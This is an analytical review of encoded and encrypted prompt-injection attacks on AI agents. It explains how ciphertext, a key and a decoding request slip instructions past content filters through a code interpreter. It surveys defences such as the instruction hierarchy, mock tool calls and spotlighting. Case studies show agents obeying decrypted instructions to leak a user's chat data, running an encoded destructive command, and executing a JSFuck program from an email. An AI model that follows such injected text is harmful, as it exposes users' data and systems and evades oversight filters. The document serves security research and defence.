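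Earlier studies of model behaviour are consistent with this. Ye and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one led by Zhang and one by Geng, in which moving instructions from one role to another often didn't change the model's output. They also cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose human attackers routinely reached a 100 percent success rate against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

### Is sandbox output trusted more than a web page?

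*Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, argues that a model trusts the output of its own sandbox (the closed environment in which a code interpreter runs) more than it trusts a fetched page. If so, the model would trust an instruction produced by a decryption script more than the same words on the page itself.

A fairly simple experiment could test this. An experimenter would give a model the same task many times, placing the same readable sentence either in a fetched page or in a script's output, at the same point in the context and with no filter in between. If the model obeyed the sentence more often when it came from the script, Adversa would be right.

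Adversa reports no such comparison. Its evidence is a set of demonstrations, including one in which Grok leaked a user's chat data, and these changed several things at once. The encryption hid the instructions from any filter that read the page. The model was also already carrying out a request to decrypt something and act on the result when the instructions appeared. Either of these could explain the success without any extra trust in the sandbox. Adversa sells a product that tracks where an agent's data came from, and that commercial interest is some reason to want a control, though not to dismiss the claim.

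The claim has some support. A model has good reason to believe its interpreter on matters of fact, because Python is usually right about arithmetic, while strangers' web pages are often wrong. Training may also have been uneven. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, wrote their adversarial examples only for browsing, so a model trained that way has seen many hostile web pages but perhaps no hostile scripts.

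On the other hand, the official ranking gives the two the same rank, and both normally arrive under the tool marker, so only the tool's name and the surrounding text distinguish them. If moving a sentence from "user" to "tool" changes as little as Ye and colleagues found, moving it from one tool to another might change even less. Their work also suggests a different explanation for one of Adversa's demonstrations. The decrypted text in its attack on Gemini was written to look like a program's error message and the model's own reasoning, so that style may explain the effect that Adversa attributes to the channel.

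None of the studies discussed here directly compares sandbox output with fetched text, so I treat Adversa's claim as a plausible hypothesis and the demonstrations as evidence that the attack as a whole worked.

### Putting untrusted text in a mock tool call

The closest behavioural evidence comes from Gros and Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI, who had hoped to use the hierarchy as a defence. They reasoned that if models give tool output the least authority, a developer could put any untrusted text inside a fake tool call. The application adds a record to the context showing that the model called a tool and the tool returned the text, although no tool ran.

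They tried this on models acting as judges. In one task, the model checked an answer to a school mathematics problem against the correct answer and marked it right or wrong. In another, it rated a response from 1 to 10, and in the third, it picked the better of two responses. The attacker controlled a response and wanted it to get a better verdict than it deserved.

The experiment tested seven models, each with five prompt layouts. The first put everything in the user message. The second moved the judge's instructions to the system message, and the third also moved the untrusted response into a mock tool result. The last two added an explicit warning not to trust the response, one with the mock tool and one without.

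For each combination of task, model and layout, the researchers had three other models search for an attack, six times each. Each search lasted seven rounds. In each round, the attacking model proposed a text and then saw how often it fooled the judge on 20 questions. The researchers then tested the best text from each search, unchanged, on 60 new questions.

Of 60 comparisons between a layout with the mock tool and one without, attack success was clearly higher with the tool in 29 and clearly lower in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. The effect was strongest for the mathematics task, where the average success rates were as follows.

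| Judge model | Ordinary layout | Mock tool | Ordinary layout with warning | Mock tool with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

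("Ordinary layout" here means instructions in the system message and the response in the user message.)

In the first row, a warning almost completely protected GPT-5.4 when the response was in the user message, but did not protect it when the same kind of response was in a tool result. Sonnet and Gemma, however, did best with the tool and the warning together.

Results for the other tasks were less clear. On the rating task, the scoring program initially used the first number in the judge's reply, so an attack could succeed just by getting the judge to repeat a score. When Gros and Gleave reran the task using the last number, the mock tool raised attack success in 11 of 18 comparisons. On the task of choosing between two responses, attacks mostly failed in every layout, except against Qwen3 8B, the weakest model.

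Gros and Gleave suspect that the models had learned to treat tools as a source of truth. Many of the successful attacks claimed that something had already checked the answer, as a real tool might report. They argue that a role marker has to convey both where a text came from and how far to trust it, and that the two can conflict.

Under the hierarchy, tools have no authority to give orders, but a tool is useful only if the model believes its results. The hierarchy therefore doesn't protect against false data that contains no orders, such as the Nike ticker that a malicious helper substituted for Netflix's.

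The study has limits as a test of the hierarchy. The models were judging responses, not carrying out a user's task, and the attacker wanted a false verdict, not an unauthorized action. The researchers searched for attacks separately in each layout, so they measured how easy it was to find a working attack, not how well the same text worked in both. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with a medium level of reasoning, success in the mock-tool layout fell to 27 percent, though they had not tuned those attacks to a reasoning model. Newer models that reason by default may do better.

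An older result looks more favourable. Gros and Gleave mention a small test in the 2025 *SecAlign* paper by Chen and colleagues, in which attacks placed in a dummy tool's output succeeded 1 percent of the time. The test used one model, GPT-4o mini, and a simple attack with no search for better wording. We would expect this difference if models had learned to spot the standard attacks but not to distrust tools.

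The study supports Adversa's claim only indirectly. It indicates that a model can trust a tool's output more than a user's message, which is the reverse of the official ranking. The mock tools were neither sandboxes nor browsers, so the study doesn't compare those two.

### Delimiters and spotlighting

Developers who can't retrain a model can still mark the untrusted text. The simplest method is to put a distinctive string, called a delimiter, before and after the text and tell the model that everything in between is data. This is easy to do, but an attacker who guesses the closing string can include it in the text, so that whatever follows appears to be outside the data. The model also has to keep applying the rule throughout a long passage that may be written to make it do otherwise.

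Hines and colleagues (2024) grouped delimiters with two more thorough methods under the name "spotlighting". In datamarking, the application inserts a special symbol throughout the untrusted text, so even text far from a delimiter is marked. In encoding, the application converts the whole text into something like Base64 and tells the model to read anything in that form as data and not obey it. The museum's page, including the marmalade sentence, would reach the model as a block of letters and digits. An attacker can't close this block early, because the application encodes the attacker's text along with the rest.

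Recent tests of delimiters aren't encouraging. Lee and colleagues tested delimiters and four other defences on AgentDojo against their own attack, which is designed to go unnoticed. Across four models, their attack succeeded unnoticed more often than the existing attacks under every defence. Delimiters therefore didn't remove the new attack's advantage, though this comparison doesn't measure how many attacks they stopped. Gros and Gleave's warnings also tell the model which text to distrust. A warning clearly helped in seven of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in three.

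Ye and colleagues would predict these mixed results. A delimiter is another signal of where text came from, and in their experiments the style of the text outweighed such signals. By this reasoning, encoding should work better, because Base64 doesn't resemble a user's writing. That is an inference, though, since neither Lee and colleagues nor Gros and Gleave tested the encoding variant. Their results therefore don't show how well it works with 2026 models.

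Encoding has a drawback even if it works. The model must decode the page without running code to answer the question, and a weaker model will make mistakes or fail altogether. A model with a code interpreter could decode the page accurately by running a script, but the script's output would be plain text again, including the marmalade sentence, and would no longer be marked as a stranger's.

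## What does a code interpreter add for an attacker?

Encoding can help attackers as well as defenders. An attacker can encode an instruction so that nothing inspecting the page can read it, then rely on the model's own tools to decode it.

### How the instruction gets through

Suppose the museum's page now contains a block of meaningless characters, a key, and a sentence asking the reader to decrypt the block in Python. A user asks when the museum opens on Sunday, and the assistant fetches the page. The attack then takes four steps:

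1. The encoded text enters the context as part of the page.
2. The decoding request persuades the model to write a short program and call the code interpreter.
3. The program runs and returns a plain English instruction to end the answer with "marmalade".
4. The model reads this instruction in the interpreter's output and follows it.

Write c for the encoded text (c stands for ciphertext, the usual word for encrypted text), k for the key and p for the payload. Decoding is then a function D that takes the first two and gives the third:

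p = D(c, k)

For Base64, k is empty because no key is needed. Fetching the page adds c, k and the decoding request to the context. The model then calls the interpreter with a program that computes D(c, k), and the output o is p. The payload therefore enters the context after the page does, and it is labeled as the interpreter's output.

A filter that inspects the page when it arrives receives the ciphertext c and the key k but not the plaintext payload p. To check the payload, the filter would have to run the decryption function D itself. Greshake and colleagues therefore expected in 2023 that encrypted payloads would get past safeguards when models could run Python programs.

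An attacker who encrypts a payload still wants the model to read it, and the simplest way to give the model the key is to put it on the same page. This would defeat ordinary encryption, which protects a message from interception only while the key stays secret, but the attacker just needs the text to be unreadable during inspection. Adversa AI points out that the page in its own attack contained everything a scanner needed to recover the payload, but that content classifiers don't run decryption when they inspect text.

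A filter that is itself a language model might decode simple text as it reads, so the claim that a filter never sees p needs some qualification. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two open models that flag harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful requests from a filter's internal activity on plain text, then applied it, without retraining, to the same requests in 19 encoded or altered forms. If the classifier still recognized the harm, the filter had probably extracted the meaning, whether or not it flagged the request.

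When invisible characters were scattered through the text, one filter extracted the meaning of 8 out of 100 requests but still passed them, and the other did so with 7. The filters blocked at most 2 in 100 requests written in genuine ciphers, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filters had decoded any of them. Early results suggested they had, but the researchers then found that the classifier was partly responding to the length of the requests. So a filter may miss an encoded payload because it didn't decode it, or it may decode the payload and still let it through. If the payload is strongly encrypted, a filter that doesn't run code almost certainly hasn't decoded it.

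### Encodings, ciphers and encryption

How much the interpreter helps depends on how hard D is for the model to compute without it. The word "marmalade" illustrates the range.

| Transformation | What "marmalade" becomes | How a model gets the word back |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | bWFybWFsYWRl | Usually unaided |
| Caesar cipher, three places | pdupdodgh | Letter by letter, with mistakes |
| AES | Random-looking bytes that depend on the key | In practice, by running code |

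Base64 replaces every three characters with four others by a fixed rule. For example, "mar" becomes "bWFy" and "mal" becomes "bWFs". These groups recur in any text, and Base64 is common in emails and source code, so models have had many chances to learn the rule in training.

If the museum's page contains the marmalade instruction in Base64, the assistant may therefore be able to read it directly, as Bing Chat did in 2023. It might first write the decoded sentence in its reasoning, or it might act on the sentence without writing it down. In the second case, p would not appear in plain form anywhere, so even a filter that checked every tool's output would not find it. The interpreter mostly adds accuracy here, which matters more for a long passage than for one word.

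A Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule is simple, but models read text in tokens that often cover several letters, so they have to split each word into letters and shift each one correctly. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o got at most 36 percent of items exactly right with a shift of 12 places, and three open models got none. In one example with a different shift, GPT-4o decoded a phrase correctly after writing out the replacement for each letter, but made mistakes when it encoded the same phrase without showing its steps.

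The mistakes can be hard to spot because they are often fluent. In an example from *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025), a model decoded "Patients with hypertension" as "patience with your expectations" and got only one other word in the sentence wrong, writing "your" instead of "their". Another model, decoding a line from *Richard II*, added two words at the start. An encoded request for "marmalade" could plausibly come back as a request for "lemonade", with no sign of the error.

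Those models are now old, and newer ones do better. In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, Chen, Chen and Yu (2026) hid encoded instructions in skill files and tested eight recent models on 139 pairings of a hidden instruction with an ordinary task. When the instructions were in a Caesar cipher, the models differed greatly in how often they tried to decode them. Dividing complete recoveries by attempts gives success rates between about 66 percent for GPT-6 Luna and 97 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But these agents could run scripts, so some of them may have shifted the letters in code, and the figures don't show how well the models would do unaided.

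AES, the most widely used modern cipher, scrambles text in blocks of 16 bytes. Each block goes through 10 to 14 rounds of substitution and mixing, and changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the result. A model therefore has no recurring patterns to learn, and one mistake in the calculation produces nonsense. Many systems also derive the key from a password by repeating a calculation, often hundreds of thousands of times.

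Adversa AI, whose attack used both AES and a derived key, concludes that a model can't decrypt such text "in-weights" and has to run code. It reports no test of this, but the conclusion is reasonable. A model might conceivably decrypt one block of AES by writing out every step, but it could hardly derive the key that way.

If the instruction on the museum's page is encrypted with AES, the assistant can't read c any better than the user can. It writes a few lines that call a standard decryption library, and the interpreter returns the marmalade instruction exactly as the attacker wrote it. There is no equivalent of the "lemonade" mistake, because modern encryption schemes usually check that the text is intact. If the model copies one character of c wrongly into its program, the program will normally return an error.

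Ranking ciphers by strength can be misleading here. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* rates the Caesar cipher as easy, with 26 possible keys, and AES as hard, with 2¹²⁸, but the number of keys matters only to someone who has to find the right one. If the attacker supplies the key, a computer can decrypt a message in either cipher in a fraction of a second.

An interpreter can make strong encryption easier for a model to decode than a Caesar cipher. Chen and colleagues ran a second version of their test in which they encrypted the final instruction with AES and gave the agent a decryption script. GPT-6 Sol recovered the complete instruction in 94 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent in the Caesar version, largely because it tried far more often. Three other models also recovered more instructions in the AES version, and four recovered fewer. The AES version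 also included a Caesar cipher step, which may have stopped some models early, so the results are not a clean comparison of the two ciphers.

The choice of modern cipher seems to matter less. When Chen and colleagues replaced AES with either of two alternatives, the recovery rate of each of the four open models varied by less than ten percentage points. We would expect this if the model only has to run a program.

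### Encoding in the PIAtlas taxonomy

The PIAtlas taxonomy sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text, using six classes divided into 34 techniques. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), derive the classes by asking what an attacker can change while still requesting the same action: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason for complying, the situation in which the model judges the request, or the form of the response.

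Obfuscation means changing how legible an instruction is. Encoding is one of eight obfuscation techniques; others include misspelling words, switching languages and splitting the instruction into pieces. Damianakis and Psounis define encoding as a transformed payload together with a request to decode it and comply. The text the attacker puts on the museum's page fits this definition.

Their listed forms of encoding include Base64, the Caesar cipher and reversed text, but not modern encryption. The list is illustrative, and they add new forms as public sources document them, so they could easily add encryption. That would require a small change to their explanation of why obfuscation works, which relies on a gap between what defences inspect and what the model can read. A model can't read text encrypted with AES. With an interpreter, the relevant gap is between what defences inspect and what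 the model can get a program to read.

The taxonomy also deliberately leaves out delivery, including the channel that brings the text to the model. A Base64 string therefore gets the same label whether the model reads it unaided or has a script decode it. This is sensible for comparing how attackers write their text, but it obscures the difference an interpreter makes. A separate technique, the counterfeit tool result, covers text that an attacker has disguised as a tool's output. The interpreter's output is a real tool result that contains the attacker's words, so it fits this category only if the decoded text also imitates something else, as the fake error message in the attack on Gemini does.

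*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections together with the user's task and the system under attack. It separates whether a user can see an injection from whether a reviewer could understand it once it was exposed. White text on the museum's page is hidden from the user, but a reviewer who inspects the page's source would find it and understand it. The same reviewer could miss an injection in a visible block of Base64 in the middle of the page, because it has to be decoded first. The paper adds that encoding doesn't guarantee a way past a filter, which may reject text simply because it looks suspicious.

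Attackers rarely rely on obfuscation alone. Of the 252 attack templates in which Damianakis and Psounis report obfuscation, only four belonged to no other class. Most also manipulated the instruction itself, for example by telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Encoding may get an instruction past inspection, but the attack still fails unless the model follows the decoded version. Because obfuscation usually accompanies other techniques, their annotators decode any hidden text before looking for them.

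### What the attacker still needs

The attacker needs a model that has an interpreter and is willing to use it. Adversa AI acknowledges that encryption doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the model can decline to run the code. In the Caesar test by Chen and colleagues, Muse Glimmer tried to decode the hidden text in 91 percent of cases and GPT-6 Luna in only 23 percent. (GPT-6 Luna also served as the judge of what each agent had done, so these figures depend partly on its reading of the records.)

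In the encrypted version, Claude Haiku 5.5 attempted decryption in 63 percent of cases but never recovered the final instruction. In general, decryption can fail if the sandbox lacks the right library or the model copies the ciphertext incorrectly.

The attacker also needs a decoding request that the model can read, and a filter can read it too. The attacker can encode some of the later steps, as Chen and colleagues did with the password and the request to use it. But they still had to start with a request in plain English, because a model is unlikely to decode text it treats as noise.

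Some models need more help from the request than others. When Chen and colleagues removed the guide to the Caesar cipher and described the text only as ciphertext, Gemma 4 31B's attempt rate fell from 63 to 23 percent, while Muse Glimmer's barely changed.

The decoding request is itself an instruction from a third party. Under the instruction hierarchy, the assistant should treat everything on the museum's page as information, so it would never run the program. If it does run the program, the injection has in a sense already succeeded once, before the payload appears. But the request looks harmless and may even fit the user's task. Someone who asks for a summary of a page might reasonably want to know what the encoded part contains, and a model that refused to decode anything would be less useful to programmers, who often work with encoded data.

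Finally, the model has to obey the payload. The encoding no longer hides the instruction at this point, so any training against injected instructions can take effect. Qwen3.8-27B recovered the complete instruction in 78 percent of the Caesar cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 6 percent. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures were 55 percent and 1 percent. Measuring only successful decoding would have made both models look far more vulnerable than they were.

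Decoding an instruction might make a model more suspicious, since an honest museum has little reason to encrypt a request about the wording of an answer. Adversa AI expects the opposite because it believes models give extra trust to output from their own sandbox. Either way, the decoded payload appears as plain text in the interpreter's tool output, where the application could in principle check it before the model reads it.

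### Code that does the harm itself

In the museum attack, the program only decrypts and returns some text, which does no harm unless the model acts on it. An attacker can instead try to get the model to run a program that does the damage itself, for example by deleting files or sending them to another computer. The attack then doesn't depend on the model obeying a payload after the program has run.

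The two differ in whether they depend on the interpreter's output reaching the model. If the application discarded that output, the marmalade instruction would fail, but a program that deletes files would still delete them.

Chang and colleagues describe a case of the second kind involving Claude's computer-use feature. The user asked Claude to follow the set-up instructions in a PDF, where an attacker had added a destructive command. Claude rejected the command when it was in plain text. When the attacker encoded it and the PDF included instructions to decode and execute it, Claude did so. The encoding had hidden the command from the model as well as from any filter. Claude could have decoded the command without executing it, which would have given it another chance to reject the plain version.

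Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction between their work and SkillTrojan (Feng and colleagues, 2026), an attack that reassembles an encrypted program over several uses of an agent's skills. The scripts in Chen and colleagues' test only return text, and the agent has to decide what to do with it.

The difference affects which protections help. If the sandbox has no network access and can't reach the user's files, a harmful program inside it can do little. But the sandbox will still return a decrypted instruction, because it is designed to return text, and the model can then act on that instruction with its other tools. In the attack on Grok, the interpreter decrypted the instructions, but the browsing tool leaked the user's data by opening a web address that contained it, so cutting off the interpreter's network access would not have prevented the leak.

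Reviewing the code before it runs has a similar weakness. Any reviewer should be worried by a program that decrypts a string and immediately executes the result, but a program that decrypts a string and prints it looks like many legitimate scripts. On the other hand, training a model to ignore instructions in tool output does not protect against directly harmful code, because the code does its damage before there is any output to ignore.

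## How well have encoded injections worked?

An encoded payload can get past a content filter that would have stopped the readable version, but the attack fails unless the model tries to decode the text, decodes it correctly and then follows the instructions. Encoding can therefore raise or lower an attacker's success rate. In a 2025 test of 28 models, plain English worked much better than Base64. Security companies have made encoded attacks work against real products, but they haven't published how often those attacks failed.

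### Decoding without an interpreter

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent with two tools. One searched a fictional company's internal records, which included a secret about a "Project Alpha", and the other fetched text from websites. A user asked the agent to summarize a blog post about AI. The post contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret and send it to the attacker's server by requesting a web address that included the secret. The researchers sent the agent straight to the post, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the post into the agent's search results.

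The attacker's server logged every request, and each version of the attack had its own address there, so the researchers could count successes without interpreting what the model had written. The agent had no filter or other defence beyond the model's own training.

The researchers started with 89 ways of wording the attack and tried each one unchanged and in 11 altered forms. Some alterations kept the text in ordinary language, for example by rephrasing it, shortening it or translating it into Hindi. Others added invisible characters, random capitals or emoji. Two encoded the whole instruction, one in Base64 and the other in binary. The researchers tried all 1,068 versions once on each of the 28 models, making nearly 30,000 attempts in total.

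The unaltered text had the highest success rate, at just over 12 percent. The only alteration that came close added control codes before the text without changing the wording. Success rates fell as the alterations became more drastic. Rall and colleagues conclude that none of the models could decode the binary version, and that even small models with 8 billion parameters now reliably detect the Base64 version.

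"Detect" is probably too strong a word, because the server could only record whether the secret arrived. The log would look the same whether a model recognized the attack and refused or took the string for junk and summarized the article around it. A model that decoded the string but got the web address slightly wrong would also have counted as a failure.

The junk explanation is quite plausible, because the researchers converted the entire instruction and don't describe adding a readable decoding request. Greshake and colleagues put such a request before their Base64 when they attacked Bing Chat in 2023. Without one, a model summarizing an article would probably not decode a string it finds there.

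Rall and colleagues also compare their result with earlier work in which Base64 had performed well, and infer that defences have improved. That work studied jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden content out of a model. A jailbreaker can ask the model to decode the text, whereas the user in the blog-post test only wanted a summary. This may explain some of the difference in results.

The agent had no code interpreter either, so the model had to do any decoding unaided. This probably explains why binary failed. Each character becomes eight digits, so the model has to convert 2,400 ones and zeros to read a 300-character instruction, without losing its place. A script could do this in one line. The study is therefore useful evidence about models that have to decode text themselves, but weak evidence about models that can run code.

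### Differences between models

The attacks' success rate varied much more between models than between alterations. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4 percent of attempts, followed by Mercury at 29.1 percent and the largest Qwen3 model at 28.3 percent. For six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, the rate rounded to 0.0 percent.

Because of these differences, the averages depend heavily on which models were tested. Calculated from the published figures, the overall success rate is about 7.5 percent, but Grok 4 alone accounts for a third of the successes. Without it, the rate would drop to about 5.1 percent. The 12 percent rate for unaltered text also depends on the choice of models.

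Rall and colleagues don't break each model's results down by alteration, so we can't tell how well Base64 worked against Grok 4. The attacks could have reached their overall rate against it even if every Base64 and binary attempt had failed, since those were only two of the 12 forms.

Wording also mattered. The 20 most effective wordings succeeded in between 5 and 15 percent of all their runs, and in up to 30 percent when unaltered. Several had been public since at least 2023. Two of them, "Based GPT" and "Role Play", remained particularly effective when altered. These results suggest that an attacker would have gained more from a better wording than from a cleverer encoding.

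A model's size didn't clearly predict how vulnerable it was. Injections succeeded against OpenAI's models at most 1.2 percent of the time, and Rall and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI trains them on the instruction hierarchy. That is a reasonable guess, but the study compared finished models from different companies, so it can't isolate the effect of one kind of training. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current ones. The researchers expect a real attacker to do better than these figures suggest, because models' responses vary from run to run and an attacker can try again.

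### When encoding helps an attacker

Rall and colleagues point out that altering the text could be more useful against an agent with a filter. To see why, write f for the probability that the text gets past any filter, r for the probability that the model then recovers the instruction correctly, and b for the probability that it obeys the recovered instruction. The attack succeeds with probability

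s = f × r × b

Readable text needs no decoding, so its r is 1. The test above had no filter, so f was 1 for every version. An encoded version could beat the readable one only if the models were more likely to obey decoded instructions, by enough to offset failed decoding. Adversa AI's claim that models give extra trust to the output of their own sandbox would imply a higher b, but testing this requires an agent with a sandbox.

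Encoded injections that succeed less often than readable ones can succeed more often once a filter is added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the museum assistant obeys the marmalade sentence 10 percent of the time once it has read it, and that it decodes an encoded version correctly half the time. Without a filter, the readable sentence succeeds 10 percent of the time and the encoded one 5 percent. If a filter stops 95 percent of readable injections but no encoded ones, the readable sentence succeeds 0.5 percent of the time, while the encoded one still succeeds 5 percent of the time, ten times as often.

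Chen and colleagues' test of encrypted skill files gives a rough estimate of b. In the Caesar cipher version, Qwen3.8-27B achieved the attacker's goal in about 8 percent of the cases in which it recovered the complete instruction, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about 2 percent. These figures come from dividing one total by the other, so they assume that the agents never reached the goal without recovering the instruction. Decoding was therefore not the main obstacle for these two models, and they might have treated a readable instruction the same way.

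Encoding can also affect b. In the attack on Claude's computer-use feature, Claude rejected a destructive command in plain text but ran an encoded version. No separate filter seems to have been involved, since Claude itself refused the plain-text command. Chang and colleagues trace the case to an October 2024 report by the security company HiddenLayer.

This comes closest to a direct comparison in which encoding helped an attack on a product, but it is a single demonstration with no success rate. The user had also asked Claude to follow the document's set-up steps, which made the attacker's command seem much more authoritative than a sentence hidden in a blog post would.

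### Few benchmarks contain encoded attacks

Chang and colleagues labeled the attacks in nine benchmarks of prompt injection and found that most of the attacks are in directly readable text. One of the nine, LLMail-Inject, has more than 208,000 attack samples, but a large benchmark can still cover a narrow range of attacks. A model's score on most of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how it handles encoded payloads.

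Chang and colleagues consider this gap easy to fill, because a program can encode the attacks that a benchmark already contains. Their own generator can encode them in Base64, hexadecimal and a simple letter-shifting cipher. By contrast, they say, a benchmark usually needs a different environment to test attacks that plant a lasting rule in an agent's memory.

Encoding the text of an injection is easy but isn't enough for a fair test. Chang and colleagues print an example in which a readable instruction becomes a bare Base64 string with no request to decode it. A benchmark extended this way would have the same problem as the blog-post test. If no attacks succeeded, the model might have been secure, or it might have ignored the string as meaningless text. To test second-order injections, the benchmark would need to add a decoding request and give the agent an interpreter.

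Chang and colleagues tested injected instructions in plain language and did not compare them with encoded ones. They took 40 simulated office tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, each with an attack, and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the attacks. Each rewritten instruction concerned the user's own task, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed what an action or answer contained without adding new actions.

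With no added defence, the rewritten attacks were much more successful:

| Model | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on 40 attempts, so seven of the attacks on Luna succeeded. Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly because it had resisted all the original attacks, so its rate could only rise. They also warn against attributing the increases to any one property, because some rewritten cases also changed the user's task and the definition of success.

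The results still matter for measuring the effect of encoding. Success can rise from zero to 17.5 percent without any encoding, just because the attack asks for something different. If a test compares an encoded instruction with a different instruction in plain text, readers can't tell whether the encoding or the change of instruction caused the difference in success.

### The attack on Grok

Adversa AI published its attack on Grok, xAI's chat assistant, on 20 August 2026 and called the technique "Cryptographic Context Injection". In the demonstration, a user asks Grok to summarize an ordinary-looking web page. Grok fetches the page and runs Python to decrypt a block of text on it. The decrypted text instructs Grok to collect the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and everything the user has typed in the conversation.

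The instructions disguise this data as a technical value that Grok needs to fetch more material. Grok adds it to a web address on the attacker's server and opens the address, which sends the data to the attacker. Adversa AI says Grok showed no warning and didn't ask the user to confirm anything. The conversation in its video included private health information, to show what an attacker could obtain.

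If Adversa's report is accurate, an encrypted injection has worked from start to finish on a live product, with the model running code to decode it. How often this works is much less clear, because Adversa gives neither a success rate nor a number of attempts, and says only that success varies by target and changes over time. Even a published rate would be imprecise if it came from few attempts. For example, 8 successes in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 20 to 60 percent.

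Adversa doesn't report trying the same instructions in plain text or in a weaker encoding. It acknowledges that it is "an empirical question" whether a weaker encoding would also get past a given product's filters. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack worked with encryption, but not that encryption was necessary.

Adversa's 2026 attack on Grok may not have needed encoding. In the test by Rall and colleagues, Grok 4 leaked data in nearly three-quarters of its attempts, and only one in six of those attempts used Base64 or binary. But that agent had no filters, and the Grok product that Adversa attacked may have had both filters and a newer model. A readable instruction might have failed against that product, which Adversa could easily have checked by trying one.

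### xAI's response and the missing replication

Adversa reported the attack to xAI on 3 June 2026, both directly and through its bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa followed up on 4 and 10 August and had received no answer when it published. It could still reproduce the attack on 19 August, 11 weeks after the first report. Neither Adversa nor the press coverage cited here mentions a later fix.

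That coverage adds little independent evidence. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) repeats Adversa's findings and describes no new test. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) comes closest to a second confirmation. It states that Grok was still leaking data at publication on 20 August, but this may rest on Adversa's test from the day before. No independent team is known to have replicated the findings.

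A replication would be valuable because Adversa sells a defence against this kind of attack. Adversa reports that it ran the Grok attack against a coding agent and that its own platform stopped the attack. It also withheld the working payload, which was responsible while the flaw remained open but makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

Adversa also used encrypted text to get Google's Gemini to produce content that its safety filters normally block, although the success rate had dropped sharply by August. According to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* (2026), the data theft does not work on Gemini because Gemini's Python tool can't reach outside websites. That may not fully explain the difference, since Adversa's report describes Grok sending the data through its browsing tool.

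### The attack on Manus

Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, tested Manus, an AI agent that can read a user's Gmail. The researchers first hid a readable injection in an email. Manus recognized the text as malicious and told the user, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*.

Salt Labs was not entirely reassured, because it believed Manus had already begun to follow the email's instructions and a security mechanism had interrupted it only when the action looked dangerous. If that is correct, an attacker only had to make the action look harmless until it was too late to stop.

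The researchers tried several ways to do this, including Base64 text that Manus was supposed to decode and run with Python. TechRadar doesn't say how those attempts went, but reports that the researchers eventually succeeded with JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript programs with only a handful of different characters. They put a very simple program in an email. Manus was apparently trying to decode and display the content, but in doing so it ran the program on the server. It warned the user only after the program had run.

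Unlike a Base64 string, which decodes to text that a model or filter can read before anything else happens, a passage of JSFuck is already a working program. The easiest way to find out what it does is to run it, so a system that tries to inspect the passage can execute it by mistake.

This attack only required the program to run, so it didn't depend on the model obeying the interpreter's output. Salt Labs used a harmless program, and TechRadar describes no stolen data. The flaw is still serious because a stranger could run code in the agent's environment by sending an email.

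The result also depends on how success is defined. Manus noticed the injection both times, so it would pass a test that required only detection. It would fail the second time if the test also required a warning early enough to prevent anything.

Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program and says it is now fixed. TechRadar does not give a success rate or the number of approaches that failed.

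Some encoded attacks on products haven't needed an interpreter to decode them. Chang and colleagues describe one that Johann Rehberger published in February 2026. He took a legitimate skill file about security practices and added instructions, in invisible Unicode characters, to run a command of the attacker's choice. When a user invoked the skill, Claude could read the hidden instructions directly. The attack also had an advantage over text on a stranger's web page, because the user had installed the skill as a trusted resource.

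### Why the rates can't be pooled

It would be convenient to combine these results into a single success rate for encoded injections, but they measure different things.

| Test | How the model decoded the text | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rall and colleagues, 28 models | Unaided | The secret reached the attacker's server | Just over 12% for unaltered text; Base64 and binary were ineffective |
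| Chen and colleagues, Caesar cipher | Unaided or with scripts | The agent achieved the attacker's goal | 6% for Qwen3.8-27B; 1% for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| HiddenLayer, Claude computer use | By following the document's instructions to decode and execute | The destructive command ran | Failed in plain text, worked when encoded; no rate |
| Adversa AI, Grok | With Python | The user's data reached the attacker's server | Worked; no published rate |
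| Salt Labs, Manus | By running JavaScript | The program ran before the warning | Worked, since fixed; no rate |

The first two rows include failed attempts, so they can be used to calculate a success rate. The last three describe attacks that researchers published because they worked. Salt Labs, for example, tried other encodings before it found one that succeeded, so counting only its final attempt would give a misleading success rate of 100 percent.

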